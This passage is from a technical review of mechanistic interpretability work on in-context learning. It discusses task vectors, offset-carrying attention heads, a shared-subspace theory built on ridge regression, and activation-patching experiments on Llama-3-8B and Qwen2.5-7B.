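| circles, 64 radii | 1 | 2 | 93.68% |
| rectangles | 2 | 2 | 91.97% |

The researchers applied the same steering formula to circles, using radii instead of offsets. They took the distance from the centre to the predicted point as the model's radius. This radius was closer to the intermediate target than to either of the original radii.

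The circle task is a weaker test of learning from examples than add-k, because any single point reveals the radius (its distance from the centre), whereas the question "2" in add-k gives no information about the offset. Vectors that merely copied the current point might also produce averages ordered by radius. All the sequences start in the same quarter of the circle, and the researchers took the vectors halfway through the clockwise ones, so the points there probably do not average out to the centre. Their average would lie further out for larger circles. The steering shows that later layers use information about the radius, but not that the model had to combine several points to obtain it.

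Clockwise and anticlockwise sequences produced two separate curves. If the model represented radius and direction of travel independently, one curve might be a shifted copy of the other, and adding a fixed vector would reverse the direction without changing the radius. Steering with such a vector would be a useful test of this independence, since the radius and direction are both known exactly.

### Addition in a pretrained model

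*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies add-k tasks, in which a model must infer a number k from examples and add it to a new number. The model was Llama-3-8B-instruct, which was trained on ordinary text. Each prompt contained five examples, with input numbers from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. The model answered 87% of the prompts correctly.

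Hu and colleagues began by looking for the attention heads that carry the offset. For each head h, they calculated its average output h_k at the final token for each offset k. They gave every head a weight c_h between 0 and 1 and formed the vector

v_k = Σ c_h h_k

They added this vector to a prompt with no examples, such as "20 →", and adjusted the weights to make the right answer more likely. A penalty proportional to the sum of the weights pushed most of them to zero, leaving 33 of the 1,024 heads. Adding up the outputs of these heads gave an accuracy of 0.85, almost as high as with examples. Selecting the same number of heads by the ranking method of Todd and colleagues gave only 0.31. That method scores each head separately, so it may miss heads that work only in combination.

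Many of the 33 heads might only make the model answer with a number. To find out which ones carry the offset itself, Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of some heads with their averages over all values of k. Accuracy was still 0.79 when only three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, kept their offset-specific outputs.

They then removed the offset-specific information from these three heads in ordinary prompts with five examples. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43, while doing the same to three other heads from the list of 33 almost never made a noticeable difference. The three heads are clearly important, but 0.43 is still far above chance for 30 offsets, so the model must have other ways to infer k when the examples are present.

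For each of the three heads, six directions explained 97% of the variance between the average outputs for the 30 offsets. Keeping only the part of each head's output within its six-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.76. A low-dimensional subspace is therefore nearly sufficient in a pretrained model too, but it has six dimensions per head even though the tasks differ in only one number.

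The six dimensions make sense if the model represents the last digit and the approximate size of the offset separately. Hu and colleagues found that the coordinates follow waves that repeat as k increases:

| Periods of the waves | Dimensions | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 and 10 | 4 | the last digit of k |
| 25 and 50 | 2 | the approximate size of k |

The wave with period 2, for example, distinguishes odd from even offsets, much like the two arcs of the helix in the small model with 32 offsets. Hu and colleagues tested the split by keeping or removing each part. They report that the last digit depends on the four-dimensional part and the tens on the two-dimensional part.

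This arrangement implies that the steering formula of Hong and colleagues should often fail in Llama. The offsets k = 4 and k = 14 differ by 10, so their vectors have the same coordinates on every wave with period 2, 5 or 10. The midpoint between the vectors has those coordinates too, so it still indicates a last digit of 4, even though the offset halfway between 4 and 14 is 9. A model can thus represent numbers within a small subspace even though the straight line between the vectors for two numbers does not pass through the vectors for the numbers between them.

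Hu and colleagues also traced how each example contributes to the result. A head's output at the final token is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier positions, so they could project each contribution onto the six-dimensional subspace. The strongest contributions came from the answers in the examples. When a prompt's examples used conflicting offsets, each answer's contribution matched the offset of its own example.

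This fits the idea that the model estimates k by combining evidence from several examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other simple tasks. Each example contributes a small task signal, and the model approximately adds these signals, giving more weight to examples that show the task more clearly.

The model may do more than simply add the signals from the examples. When all the examples used the same offset, the strengths of the signals from different examples tended to be negatively correlated across prompts. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later examples compensate for an error in an earlier signal. This evidence is correlational, and would be stronger if they had introduced an error into one signal and observed the others change in response.

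### Good predictions and poorly stated rules

A model can answer new questions correctly without having inferred the intended concept. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) compares models' predictions from examples with the rules they generate when asked.

Each item in their prompts had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a label of "HELP" or "HURT". A hidden rule determined the label from a few of the attributes. For example, an item might help only if its first attribute is at least medium and its fifth is at most medium. Other rules required at least one condition to hold, or at least a certain number of them. The researchers used 48 rules and gave the models 100 or 200 labelled examples of each.

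Many rules can fit a short list of examples, so a model that states the wrong rule may have seen too few examples. Liu and colleagues ruled this out by enumerating every rule of the right form. Only the intended rule fitted the evidence in 47 of the 48 cases with 100 examples, and in all 48 with 200.

Four models predicted the labels of new items with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83. The rules they stated gave an accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.63 on the same items, where guessing gives 0.50. The four included an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B, the model from the country puzzles:

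| Items labelled "HELP" must meet | Gemma's direct predictions | Predictions from Gemma's stated rules |
|---|---|---|
| every condition | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| at least one condition | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| a minimum number of conditions | 0.67 | 0.51 |

No model identified the exact set of relevant attributes. On average, they listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes as relevant, which is nearly all of them. Asking the models to reason step by step or to revise their rules did not consistently help. Gemma reached an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.94 when the prompt stated the correct rule, so applying rules was not the main difficulty.

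Liu and colleagues did not examine internal vectors, and a model may represent a rule that it cannot state. Their results therefore do not contradict the findings about hidden countries and offsets. But the direct predictions were also far from perfect, even though the examples determined almost every answer. The models may have used something cruder than the full rule, such as the similarity of a new item to the labelled examples.

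The two kinds of task also differ in what the model has to learn from the examples. Gemma has already learned which country a city is in, so the examples only have to indicate which known facts to combine. The artificial rules are new, so the model has to construct them from the examples. Yan and colleagues found a similar difference between recognizing a task from training and learning a new one.

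Training can narrow the gap between predicting and stating. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on rules that require a minimum number of conditions, and tested it on new combinations of attributes:

| Training | Accuracy of direct predictions | Share of rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| stating rules | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| stating rules and predicting labels | 0.98 | 0.97 |

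The model that learned only to state rules lost its ability to predict labels directly. A correctly stated rule is thus no guarantee that the model uses the rule when it answers, just as good predictions are no guarantee that it can state one. (The model may also have stopped following the format of the prediction prompts, which would lower the score for a different reason.)

### Testing hidden variables across languages

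The prompts in the country puzzles refer to a country through a city, a university or a landmark, but they are all in English. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the language of a prompt may affect which facts a model can recall. Their patching method would extend easily to other languages. For example, one could copy the layer 24 heads from a German prompt that pairs universities with calling codes into a Chinese prompt that pairs cities with capitals. If the heads carry a language-agnostic country, the model should answer "Bern" in Chinese.

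The addition tasks do not test language independence either. Numerals such as "5" and "9" look the same in English, German and many other languages, so a prompt made of numerals has no clear input language. Testing whether an offset learned from French examples also works on German questions would require number words.

The country experiments also do not show how many dimensions the concept has. Hong and colleagues copied the heads' complete outputs without isolating a subspace. The forty countries have no natural order, and their vectors could span as many as 39 dimensions after their mean is subtracted. Tang and colleagues' hypothesis requires tasks to differ along only a few dimensions, and the evidence for that here comes from the numerical tasks.

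The small models' training favours simple geometry. Each model had 128 dimensions and learned a single family of tasks, so it never had to distinguish addition from translation or represent unrelated knowledge in the same space. Llama had to do both, and its representation of the offset was more complicated than a line but still compact.

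## From shared concepts to tasks with few dimensions

Tang and colleagues ask whether a model learns from examples by estimating a position along a few shared dimensions. In a single sentence of their introduction, they call this question "related to" the findings of Dumas and colleagues and of Hong and colleagues on disentangled and language-agnostic concepts. Those findings motivate the question, but none of the proofs depends on them.

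### The argument from concepts to tasks

The comparison suggests an argument that Tang and colleagues do not write out:

1. Models hold some hidden variables separately from the surface form of a text, such as its language or wording.
2. A task that a prompt shows only through examples is a hidden variable of this kind.
3. The tasks of one family differ along a few shared coordinates.
4. Learning from examples therefore means estimating those coordinates.

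Patching experiments support the first claim for word meanings and countries, and task vectors give some support to the second. The claim about shared coordinates is new. A model can separate a variable from the wording of a prompt however many dimensions the variable takes up. For instance, the countries in Hong and colleagues' puzzles could take up dozens of dimensions even though a patch can replace one country with another. In the two cited papers, the closest support for shared coordinates comes from the same group's small models of numerical and geometric tasks.

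Tang and colleagues also describe the earlier evidence as being about "language-agnostic concept directions". This goes beyond what Dumas and colleagues showed, because they replaced whole vectors and never isolated a direction.

Shared coordinates also don't imply that the model estimates a task's coordinates. The tasks could all lie in one plane while the model recognizes each one from a stored list instead of estimating its position. To distinguish these possibilities, one would have to test the model on a task at a new position in the plane.

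Tang and colleagues assume the shared coordinates rather than deriving them from earlier findings, and work out the consequences in a simple linear model.

### A linear model of a task family

Each example in the model pairs an input x, a vector with d entries, with a number y. A task is a vector of weights w, and the answer is y = w · x. Every task in the family has the form

w = Uβ

The columns of the matrix U are r perpendicular unit vectors shared by all tasks. The r numbers in β identify the task, and r is much smaller than d. For example, x might list 1,000 facts about a house, and each task might be to predict prices in a different city. If prices in every city depend only on floor area and age, r is 2, and β contains one city's weights for those two facts.

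Because w · x = β · (Uᵀx), the answer depends on the input only through its *concept coordinates*, z = Uᵀx. The other d − r coordinates, t, are nuisance coordinates, which vary between inputs but don't affect the answer.

As a stand-in for a transformer, Tang and colleagues use *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights that minimise

(1/M) Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ|w|²

Here M is the number of examples, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The solution is

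ŵ = (S + λI)⁻¹ (1/M) Σ xᵢyᵢ, where S = (1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

Ridge regression receives no information about U. Tang and colleagues nevertheless prove that its prediction always splits exactly into two terms:

prediction = z · β̂ + Δ(x)

The vector β̂ is the estimate that ridge regression would produce from only the concept coordinates. The remainder Δ(x) is the *leakage*, which arises because the method also gives weight to nuisance coordinates.

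A case with two dimensions shows how this happens. Let U = (1, 0), β = 2 and λ = 0.1, so the correct answer is always twice the first coordinate. If the examples have the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), both answers are 2, and

S + λI = [[1.1, 0.5], [0.5, 0.6]] and (1/M) Σ xᵢyᵢ = (2, 1)

Solving for the weights gives ŵ ≈ (1.707, 0.244). With the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the off-diagonal entries of S are zero and the weights are (1.818, 0).

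| Inputs in the examples | Estimated weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (1.707, 0.244) | 1.707 | 2.439 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1.818, 0) | 1.818 | 1.818 |

The right answer is 2 in every case. The concept estimate β̂ is 2/1.1 ≈ 1.818 for both sets of examples, which is below 2 because of the penalty. In the first set, the second coordinate tends to be positive when the answer is positive, so ridge regression uses it to make up part of the shortfall. The prediction then depends on a coordinate that is irrelevant to the task. In the second set, the values 1 and −1 cancel, so the second coordinate doesn't affect the prediction.

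### The error bound

The main theorem of Tang and colleagues limits the size of both terms. It assumes inputs with a normal distribution, labels without noise, a penalty λ that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, and no correlation in the population between concept and nuisance coordinates. Leaving out constants, the prediction error is, with high probability, at most

|z| √L / M + (|t| + R|z|/√M) · R√(L/M)

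The first term bounds the error in the concept estimate, and the second bounds the leakage. L is r plus a term for the desired confidence level, so the first term depends on r and not on d. R measures the overall size of the nuisance coordinates and is roughly the square root of their total variance. If the concept and nuisance coordinates are correlated in the population, the leakage bound gains a term that does not shrink as M grows.

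Tang and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that the leading terms for estimation and for sensitivity to nuisance scale with r. For the leakage term, this holds only if R stays bounded. Suppose that the nuisance is *isotropic*, meaning that each of its d − r coordinates has the same variance s² and none of them correlate. R is then about s√(d − r), and so is the typical length of t. The main part of the leakage bound becomes

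s²(d − r) √(L/M)

Doubling the number of nuisance coordinates doubles this bound, and returning it to its original value takes four times as many examples. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that ridge regression on the full input will have such a dependence unless something limits the scale of the nuisance. One remedy they mention is whitening, which rescales the inputs so that every direction has variance 1. But whitening alone leaves a total nuisance variance of d − r, so R still grows with d.

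An upper bound can grow even when the true error does not, so a direct calculation is more convincing. Let r = 1 and β = 2, let every input coordinate be independent with variance 1, and let λ be close to zero. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and ridge regression picks the shortest. This is the projection of w onto the space that the example inputs span, which retains on average a fraction M/d of the squared length of w. The typical (root-mean-square) error on a new input is therefore 2√(1 − M/d). For 20 examples:

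| Dimensions of the input | Error of ridge regression | Error of a learner that knows U |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 0 |

Always answering 0 would give an error of 2, so with 1,000 dimensions ridge regression has learned almost nothing. A learner given U needs only one example, because it can divide y by z.

Under this split, all of the error in this table is leakage. β̂ is exactly right, but ridge regression never computes it separately, because that would require U. A rate that depends only on r therefore describes a learner that is given the relevant directions. The same is true with noisy labels. Tang and colleagues prove that noise of standard deviation σ adds an error of about σ√(r/M) for a learner restricted to the concept coordinates, and they caution that the result does not extend to ridge regression on the full input.

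### The same estimate as Bayesian inference

A Bayesian learner begins with a probability distribution over possible tasks, the prior, and updates it as examples arrive. Tang and colleagues show that β̂ is the mean of the updated distribution if each entry of β has a standard normal prior and the labels have noise of variance σ² = Mλ. In the two-dimensional example, M is 2 and λ is 0.1, so σ² is 0.2. The updated distribution for β has mean 1.818 and standard deviation 0.30. Two more examples with the same concept coordinate and answer would raise the mean to 1.905 and lower the standard deviation to 0.22.

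Both sets of examples in the table give the same distribution, because their first coordinates are identical and the Bayesian learner does not use the second. Changing a nuisance coordinate of the query does not change the learner's prediction either.

Ridge regression on the full input can also be read as Bayesian inference, but its prior treats all d weights as equally likely to matter. The two learners apply the same rule to the same examples and differ only in the prior. Whether a model can learn a task from few examples therefore depends on whether it has acquired the narrower prior, which a single prompt cannot supply.

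### Recovering the subspace from several tasks

Tang and colleagues also ask when data would reveal U. For one task t, the average of x times y is

E[xy | t] = ΛUβₜ

where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If Λ is known, multiplying by its inverse gives Uβₜ, which is a single vector in the subspace. Recovering a subspace of r dimensions therefore takes at least r tasks, and their vectors must not all lie in a smaller subspace. For example, the tasks (2, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) together identify the plane of the first two axes, but either one alone identifies only a line.

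Even an unlimited number of tasks can identify only the subspace, not the axes within it. For any rotation R, replacing U by UR and β by Rᵀβ leaves every task unchanged, because URRᵀβ = Uβ. In the example, the first task has coordinates (2, 1), or (2.12, −0.71) after turning the axes by 45 degrees. If one of the original axes stood for floor area and the other for age, the data would not show that this pair was more meaningful than the rotated one. Locatello and colleagues found the same obstacle for independent factors in general. The linear model therefore justifies searching for a concept subspace, but not expecting individual directions within it to correspond to separate concepts.

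If positive and negative values of β are equally common, pooling the data from all tasks makes the average of xy zero, because the tasks cancel. Tang and colleagues conclude that this method needs to know which examples belong to which task. Other methods can use pooled data. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) averages y²xxᵀ over the pooled examples and takes the r directions in which the result is largest. For independent inputs of variance 1, the expected value of y²xxᵀ for one task contains the term 2wwᵀ, which doesn't cancel because it is the same for w and −w.

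This older paper already contains the task family that Tang and colleagues study. According to *Few-shot Multi-Task Learning of Linear Invariant Features with Meta Subspace Pursuit* (2024), researchers have analysed the linear model with a shared subspace extensively as a first step towards understanding how a learner can benefit from related tasks. Tang and colleagues add the exact split for ridge regression and propose looking for a corresponding subspace inside a language model.

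### How training can supply the subspace

Pretraining could give a transformer the knowledge of U that ridge regression lacks. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) proved a result of this kind for a small transformer in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*. In their tasks, y is a polynomial in w · x, plus noise, and w comes from a fixed r-dimensional subspace. The transformer is trained on prompts from many such tasks.

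After training, the number of examples that the transformer needs in a prompt grows as a power of r and does not depend on d, whereas any method that uses only the prompt needs at least about d examples. The number of training tasks required, however, grows as a power of d. The feedforward layer learns the subspace during training, and the attention layer then uses the examples in the prompt to fit the particular function.

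In an experiment with a GPT-2 model and r = 8, Oko and colleagues raised d from 16 to 32. The transformer needed almost the same number of examples as before, while two standard methods that learned from the prompt alone needed more. This supports the idea that learning from examples can depend mainly on r, but the evidence comes from a model trained on thousands of tasks from one artificial family, not from a property of ridge regression.

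The subspace that a model acquires also limits what it can learn later. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied a single layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax), which predicts

v · xᵀQKᵀc, where c = (1/M) Σ xᵢyᵢ

Here v is a number, and Q and K are matrices that the model learns. If training turned QKᵀ into the projection UUᵀ, the model would remove the nuisance part of c before making a prediction. In the two-dimensional example, c is (2, 1) for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0). Projecting it gives (2, 0), and with v = 1 the prediction for (1, 3) is exactly 2.

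Kwon and colleagues drew the training tasks from several overlapping low-dimensional subspaces. They proved that the trained model can handle any task in the combined span of these subspaces, including combinations that never occur in training. For instance, if some tasks use the first and second coordinates and others use the first and third, the model can also learn a task that uses only the second and third. Outside the span, the error grows with the angle between the new task and the span. A model that projects the task vector perfectly onto the span loses the part outside it. At 30 degrees to the span, this part is half as long as the whole vector (sin 30° = 0.5).

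This partly supports the claim that a model estimates coordinates, because a model that only recognized its training tasks would fail on new combinations. It does not show whether language models learn this way from ordinary text, since their training data do not consist of prompts from one linear family.

### Inference over a family of concepts

The idea that a model infers a hidden concept from examples is older than the subspace version. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, with the first Bayesian account. They suppose that every training document has a hidden concept θ. The concept governs a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between unseen states and produces one token in each. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer θ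 from the earlier part of the document. A prompt with examples then makes use of the same ability:

p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

In their illustration, a biography typically gives a person's name, nationality and occupation. A prompt might give the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then end with "Marie Curie was". Each example fits the biography concept, although an ordinary biography would not follow "German" with another person's name.

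Xie and colleagues proved that the unnatural jumps need not prevent learning. The weight on a wrong concept, relative to the right one, is roughly eⁿʳ, where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is −0.5, ten examples reduce the relative weight to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. r is negative whenever the evidence in each example outweighs the distortion from the jumps, so longer examples help. If r is negative for every wrong concept, the prediction becomes optimal as the number of examples grows.

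To test the account, they trained small transformers on artificial text from five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. This learning failed when the training text came from only one concept. It also failed when the training text contained random transitions between tokens, so a variety of word sequences was not enough. Finally, it failed when the prompts came from five new random concepts.

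The estimate in the linear model is a special case of the same integral, with β in place of θ, but the assumptions about the concept differ. For Xie and colleagues, θ is a table of transition probabilities. With ten hidden states, the table has 90 free numbers, and nothing in the theory requires the tables for different concepts to vary along a few shared directions. Xie and colleagues also assume only that the model predicts its training text accurately, and they make no claim about its internal vectors. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, learned from the examples better than the transformers did.

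The new concepts were random and had no reason to lie near the old ones, so the failure on them is not evidence against shared coordinates. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts if each concept combined a semantic part with a syntactic part, because an unseen concept could then be a new combination of a familiar meaning and a familiar operation. This is close to the idea of shared coordinates, but they did not test it.

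### One direction for each task

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, also describe the hidden concept geometrically, but differently from Tang and colleagues. Each of K tasks, such as naming a country's capital, has its own vector aₖ, and a second vector bₖ that distinguishes the items within the task. All these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Ignoring noise, a question word is 0.1aₖ ± bₖ and its answer is aₖ ± bₖ, so adding aₖ to the question gives approximately the answer.

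For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Suppose one question word is (0.1, 1) and its answer is (1, 1), while another question word is (0.1, −1) and its answer is (1, −1). Adding a to the first question word gives (1.1, 1), which points in almost the same direction as its answer. Bu and colleagues found roughly this arrangement for countries and capitals in a late layer of GPT-2 medium.

They then proved which training data lead a one-layer transformer with a residual stream to learn to extract aₖ. Training succeeds on sentences that name the task, such as a question about a country's capital followed by the answer. The extracted vector then points towards aₖ and is nearly perpendicular to everything else. Training fails on prompts of only word pairs, because the same item vectors occur in the examples and in the question, and the model partly memorizes them. For example, if the extracted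 vector were (0.6, −0.8) instead of (1, 0), adding it to the question word's vector (0.1, 1) would give (0.7, 0.2), which loses most of the information about the item. In a simulation, the error of a model trained only on word pairs stayed at about 20%.

Oko et al. and Kwon et al., by contrast, trained successfully on prompts made of example pairs. The theories do not yet agree on what kind of training text teaches a model to infer a task, though they do not formally contradict each other, since the tasks in these two papers are regression problems and their models differ.

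When a prompt is compatible with several tasks, Bu and colleagues expect the extracted vector to be an average of the corresponding aₖ, weighted according to how likely each task is. Yan and colleagues observed a similar average in their dice experiment. The theory also covers new tasks whose vectors are combinations of the learned ones with non-negative weights. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to some factual tasks with one-token answers.

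| Account | What the examples determine | Dimensions needed for K tasks | New tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | the probability of each concept in a family | not specified | none outside the family |
| Bu and colleagues | one of K directions, or a weighted average | K | non-negative combinations of known tasks |
| Tang and colleagues | r coordinates | r | any position in the subspace |

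Any K task vectors fit into a subspace of K dimensions, so w = Uβ is trivially true if r can be as large as K. The hypothesis of shared coordinates is nontrivial only when r is smaller than K. Addition in Llama meets this condition, since each head that Hu and colleagues studied needed six dimensions for 30 offsets. It is less obvious that relations such as a country's capital and a person's native language share coordinates.

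### From task weights to activations

The subspace in the linear model consists of directions in the input and in the task's weights. A patching experiment needs a subspace of the model's activations, which is a different space. Tang and colleagues connect them with a further hypothesis, that at some layer the internal vector has the form

s = Tβ̂ + nuisance

where T is a fixed matrix and the nuisance has little direct effect on the output. They state that their theory does not prove how a transformer learns from examples internally, and they treat this formula as a hypothesis to test.

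The formula requires the activations to vary linearly with the task's coordinates, but there are known exceptions. Hong and colleagues' model with 32 offsets needed three dimensions to represent a single number, and Llama arranges offsets in waves. A family with r coordinates may therefore occupy more than r dimensions of the residual stream, or lie on a curve within them. For relations between words, nobody has independently identified β or counted its entries, so the theory does not predict how many dimensions an experiment should find.

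If the hypothesis is right, copying Tβ̂ from an intact prompt into a spoiled one should restore much of the model's accuracy, and copying the rest of the vector should not. This result would show that the task information occupies few dimensions, but not that the tasks share coordinates, because the same result would be expected under the geometry of Bu and colleagues. In that geometry, each task has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so the vectors for 30 tasks would still fill only 30 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B.

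## Testing a shared task subspace in two language models

Tang and colleagues tested their hypothesis on factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They ran the main tests on Llama-3-8B and repeated them on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

### Finding the subspace

The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset of statements that link a subject to an object through a relation. Tang and colleagues used 34 relations, with 90 test questions for each. An intact prompt contained 12 examples of one relation before the question. A spoiled prompt had the same format and length, but its examples did not follow a consistent relation, for instance because the researchers had shuffled the answers.

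They first copied the whole final-token vector from the intact run into the spoiled run, one layer at a time. This had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14, a visible effect in layers 15 to 20, and a steeply rising effect after layer 21. They chose layer 30 for the remaining tests. It is the second-to-last of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, which are numbered from 0, so the model has almost finished its computation by then.

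They estimated the subspace in four steps:

1. They ran the model on n intact prompts and stored the final-token vectors at layer 30 as the rows of a matrix H.
2. For each prompt, they took the output vector of the first token of the correct answer, and stored these vectors as the rows of a matrix Y.
3. They computed C = HᵀY/n, which measures how strongly each direction in the activations goes together with each direction in the output vectors.
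4. They applied singular value decomposition, which writes C as a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ, and kept the directions uₖ with the largest σₖ until their squares made up 98% of the total.

This gave 68 to 73 directions out of 4,096. The number hardly depended on how many examples the prompts contained. It fell from 69 to 61 when the estimate used more prompts, probably because a small sample adds some directions that are only noise.

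### Patching and swapping relations

The main experiment copied either the part of the vector inside the subspace or the part outside it. The recovery rate is the gain over the baseline divided by the gap between the baseline and the intact prompt. For the part inside the subspace in Llama, it is (60.5 − 40.0) / (66.0 − 40.0), or 78.8%.

| Copied into the baseline run | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Recovery | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Recovery |
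|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40.0% | 0% | 32.5% | 0% |
| the part inside the subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% | 53.0% | 83.7% |
| the part outside the subspace | 40.0% | 0% | 21.0% | negative |
| the whole vector | 65.5% | 98.1% | 57.0% | 100% |
| *intact prompt, no patch* | 66.0% | – | 57.0% | – |

The subspace had 73 dimensions in Llama and 45 of 3,584 in Qwen, less than 2% of the total in each model. Patching it restored about four fifths of the lost accuracy in both.

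Two details make the figures less precise than they look. Tang and colleagues describe the Llama baseline both as a run with spoiled examples and as a run with no examples, which are different starting points. Every accuracy in the table is also a multiple of half a percentage point, as it would be if each test used 200 questions. With 200 questions, the standard error of the 60.5% would be about 3.5 points, which is small compared with the effect of the subspace but not with the gap between the subspace and the whole vector.

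The researchers also tried to redirect the model from one relation to another. They chose entities with two relations, such as countries, which have both a capital and an official language. While the model processed a prompt about one relation, they inserted the vector from a prompt about the same entity and the other relation, then counted how often the model gave the answer for the inserted relation. Replacing the whole vector succeeded in 76.0% of cases in one direction and 64.0% in the other, about as often as the model answers ordinary prompts for those relations correctly.

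They then compared the learned subspace with two others of the same dimension:

| Subspace replaced in Llama-3-8B | Predictions that followed the inserted relation |
|---|---|
| none | 2.5% |
| learned subspace | 58.8% |
| random subspace | 2.3% |
| subspace estimated from an unrelated task | 3.3% |

In Qwen, the learned subspace succeeded in 59.0% and 56.0% of cases in the two directions, compared with 8.0% and 5.0% for everything outside it.

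The random subspace is a weak control. On average, 73 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain only 1.8% of the squared length of the difference between two vectors, so patching along them changes very little. This control rules out that any 73 dimensions would work. A stronger control would use other directions along which the two runs differ as much as they do in the task subspace.

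A noise experiment has a similar problem. When Tang and colleagues added noise twice as long as the activation vector, accuracy fell to the low 20s (percent) if the noise lay inside the subspace, but stayed at about two thirds if it lay outside or in all directions. Noise of a fixed length is about 7.4 times as strong in each direction when it is spread over the 73 dimensions inside the subspace as when it is spread over the 4,023 outside it (the square root of 4,023/73). The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the noise's direction from the effect of its concentration.

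### When the rest of the vector also helps

In an appendix experiment, the results for the part outside the subspace are less clear-cut. Tang and colleagues took the difference between the vectors from a prompt with examples and a prompt with none. They split this difference into the parts inside and outside the subspace and added each part to the run with no examples.

| | 1 example | 12 examples |
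|---|---|---|
| ordinary prompt with examples | 55% | 75% |
| only the part inside the subspace | 51% | about 66% |
| only the part outside the subspace | 39% | 58% |

With 12 examples, the outside part reached 58%. If the model scored about 40% without examples, as in the main experiment, the outside part restored roughly half of the gain, whereas in the main experiment it restored none. Tang and colleagues accept that directions outside the subspace contain useful information, perhaps about the particular entity or how confident the answer should be. They describe the subspace as the dominant carrier of the task, not the only one, and the appendix result supports that weaker description. It also means that the 0% in the main table depends on the set-up and is not a general fact about the other 4,023 dimensions.

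### The same relation in different formats

A representation of the task should not depend on how the prompt is laid out. Tang and colleagues wrote prompts for five relations in symbolic, question-and-answer and ordinary prose formats. They subtracted the vector of the same question without examples from each prompt's vector, and measured how well the results clustered by relation and by format. They used the *silhouette score*, which compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones.

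| Part of the vector | Clustering by relation | Clustering by format |
|---|---|---|
| whole vector | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| inside the subspace | 0.411 | −0.007 |
| outside the subspace | 0.022 | 0.173 |

Inside the subspace, the vectors grouped by relation and not by format. When the researchers rewrote the same prompt in another format, the two vectors' components inside the subspace had a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the whole vectors and 0.79 for the components outside it. This is good evidence that the subspace excludes most of the information about format. However, the evidence comes only from clustering, as the researchers did not patch vectors from one format into another.

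Tang and colleagues also looked for signs of estimation. For eight relations, they built 50 sets of examples and tracked the coordinates in the subspace as the number of examples rose from 1 to 10. With one example, the coordinates depended heavily on which example was used. With more examples, the coordinates from different sets moved closer together, mostly as the number rose from one to four. An estimate of β in the linear model would also vary less as examples were added.

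### Choosing between French and Spanish

One experiment comes closer to the research on translation. Tang and colleagues built prompts from English words and their translations, such as "water → eau". The translations in each prompt were either all French or all Spanish, and the prompt did not name the language, so the model had to infer it from the examples. They kept only words whose French and Spanish translations were single tokens and did not overlap. In place of the spoiled prompt, they used a prompt with examples in the other language.

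At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the 98% threshold selected 92 dimensions. Ordinary prompts gave an accuracy of 73.0% for French and 72.0% for Spanish.

| Copied part | Accuracy in French after a patch into a Spanish prompt | Recovery | Swap from French to Spanish | Swap from Spanish to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole vector | 52.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| inside the subspace | 29.6% | 40.5% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
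| outside the subspace | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The subspace recovered a smaller share of the accuracy than it did for factual relations, but the swaps were more successful. These results are hard to reconcile because patching a French run into a Spanish prompt and swapping from Spanish to French appear to be the same operation, yet the whole vector succeeded 52.6% of the time in one test and 72.0% in the other. The tests probably used different questions or scoring rules, so the 40.5% and the 65.3% should not be compared directly.

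Every input word in the experiment was English, and the two tasks differed only in the language of the answer. The experiment does not test whether the subspace for a relation such as country-to-capital, estimated from English prompts, also works in French ones. That would be the task equivalent of what Dumas and colleagues tested for words. The French-or-Spanish result is closer to their finding that a patch can change the output language.

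### How a subspace patch can mislead

Patching along a subspace can change a model's output even when the model does not normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a patch can act through a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

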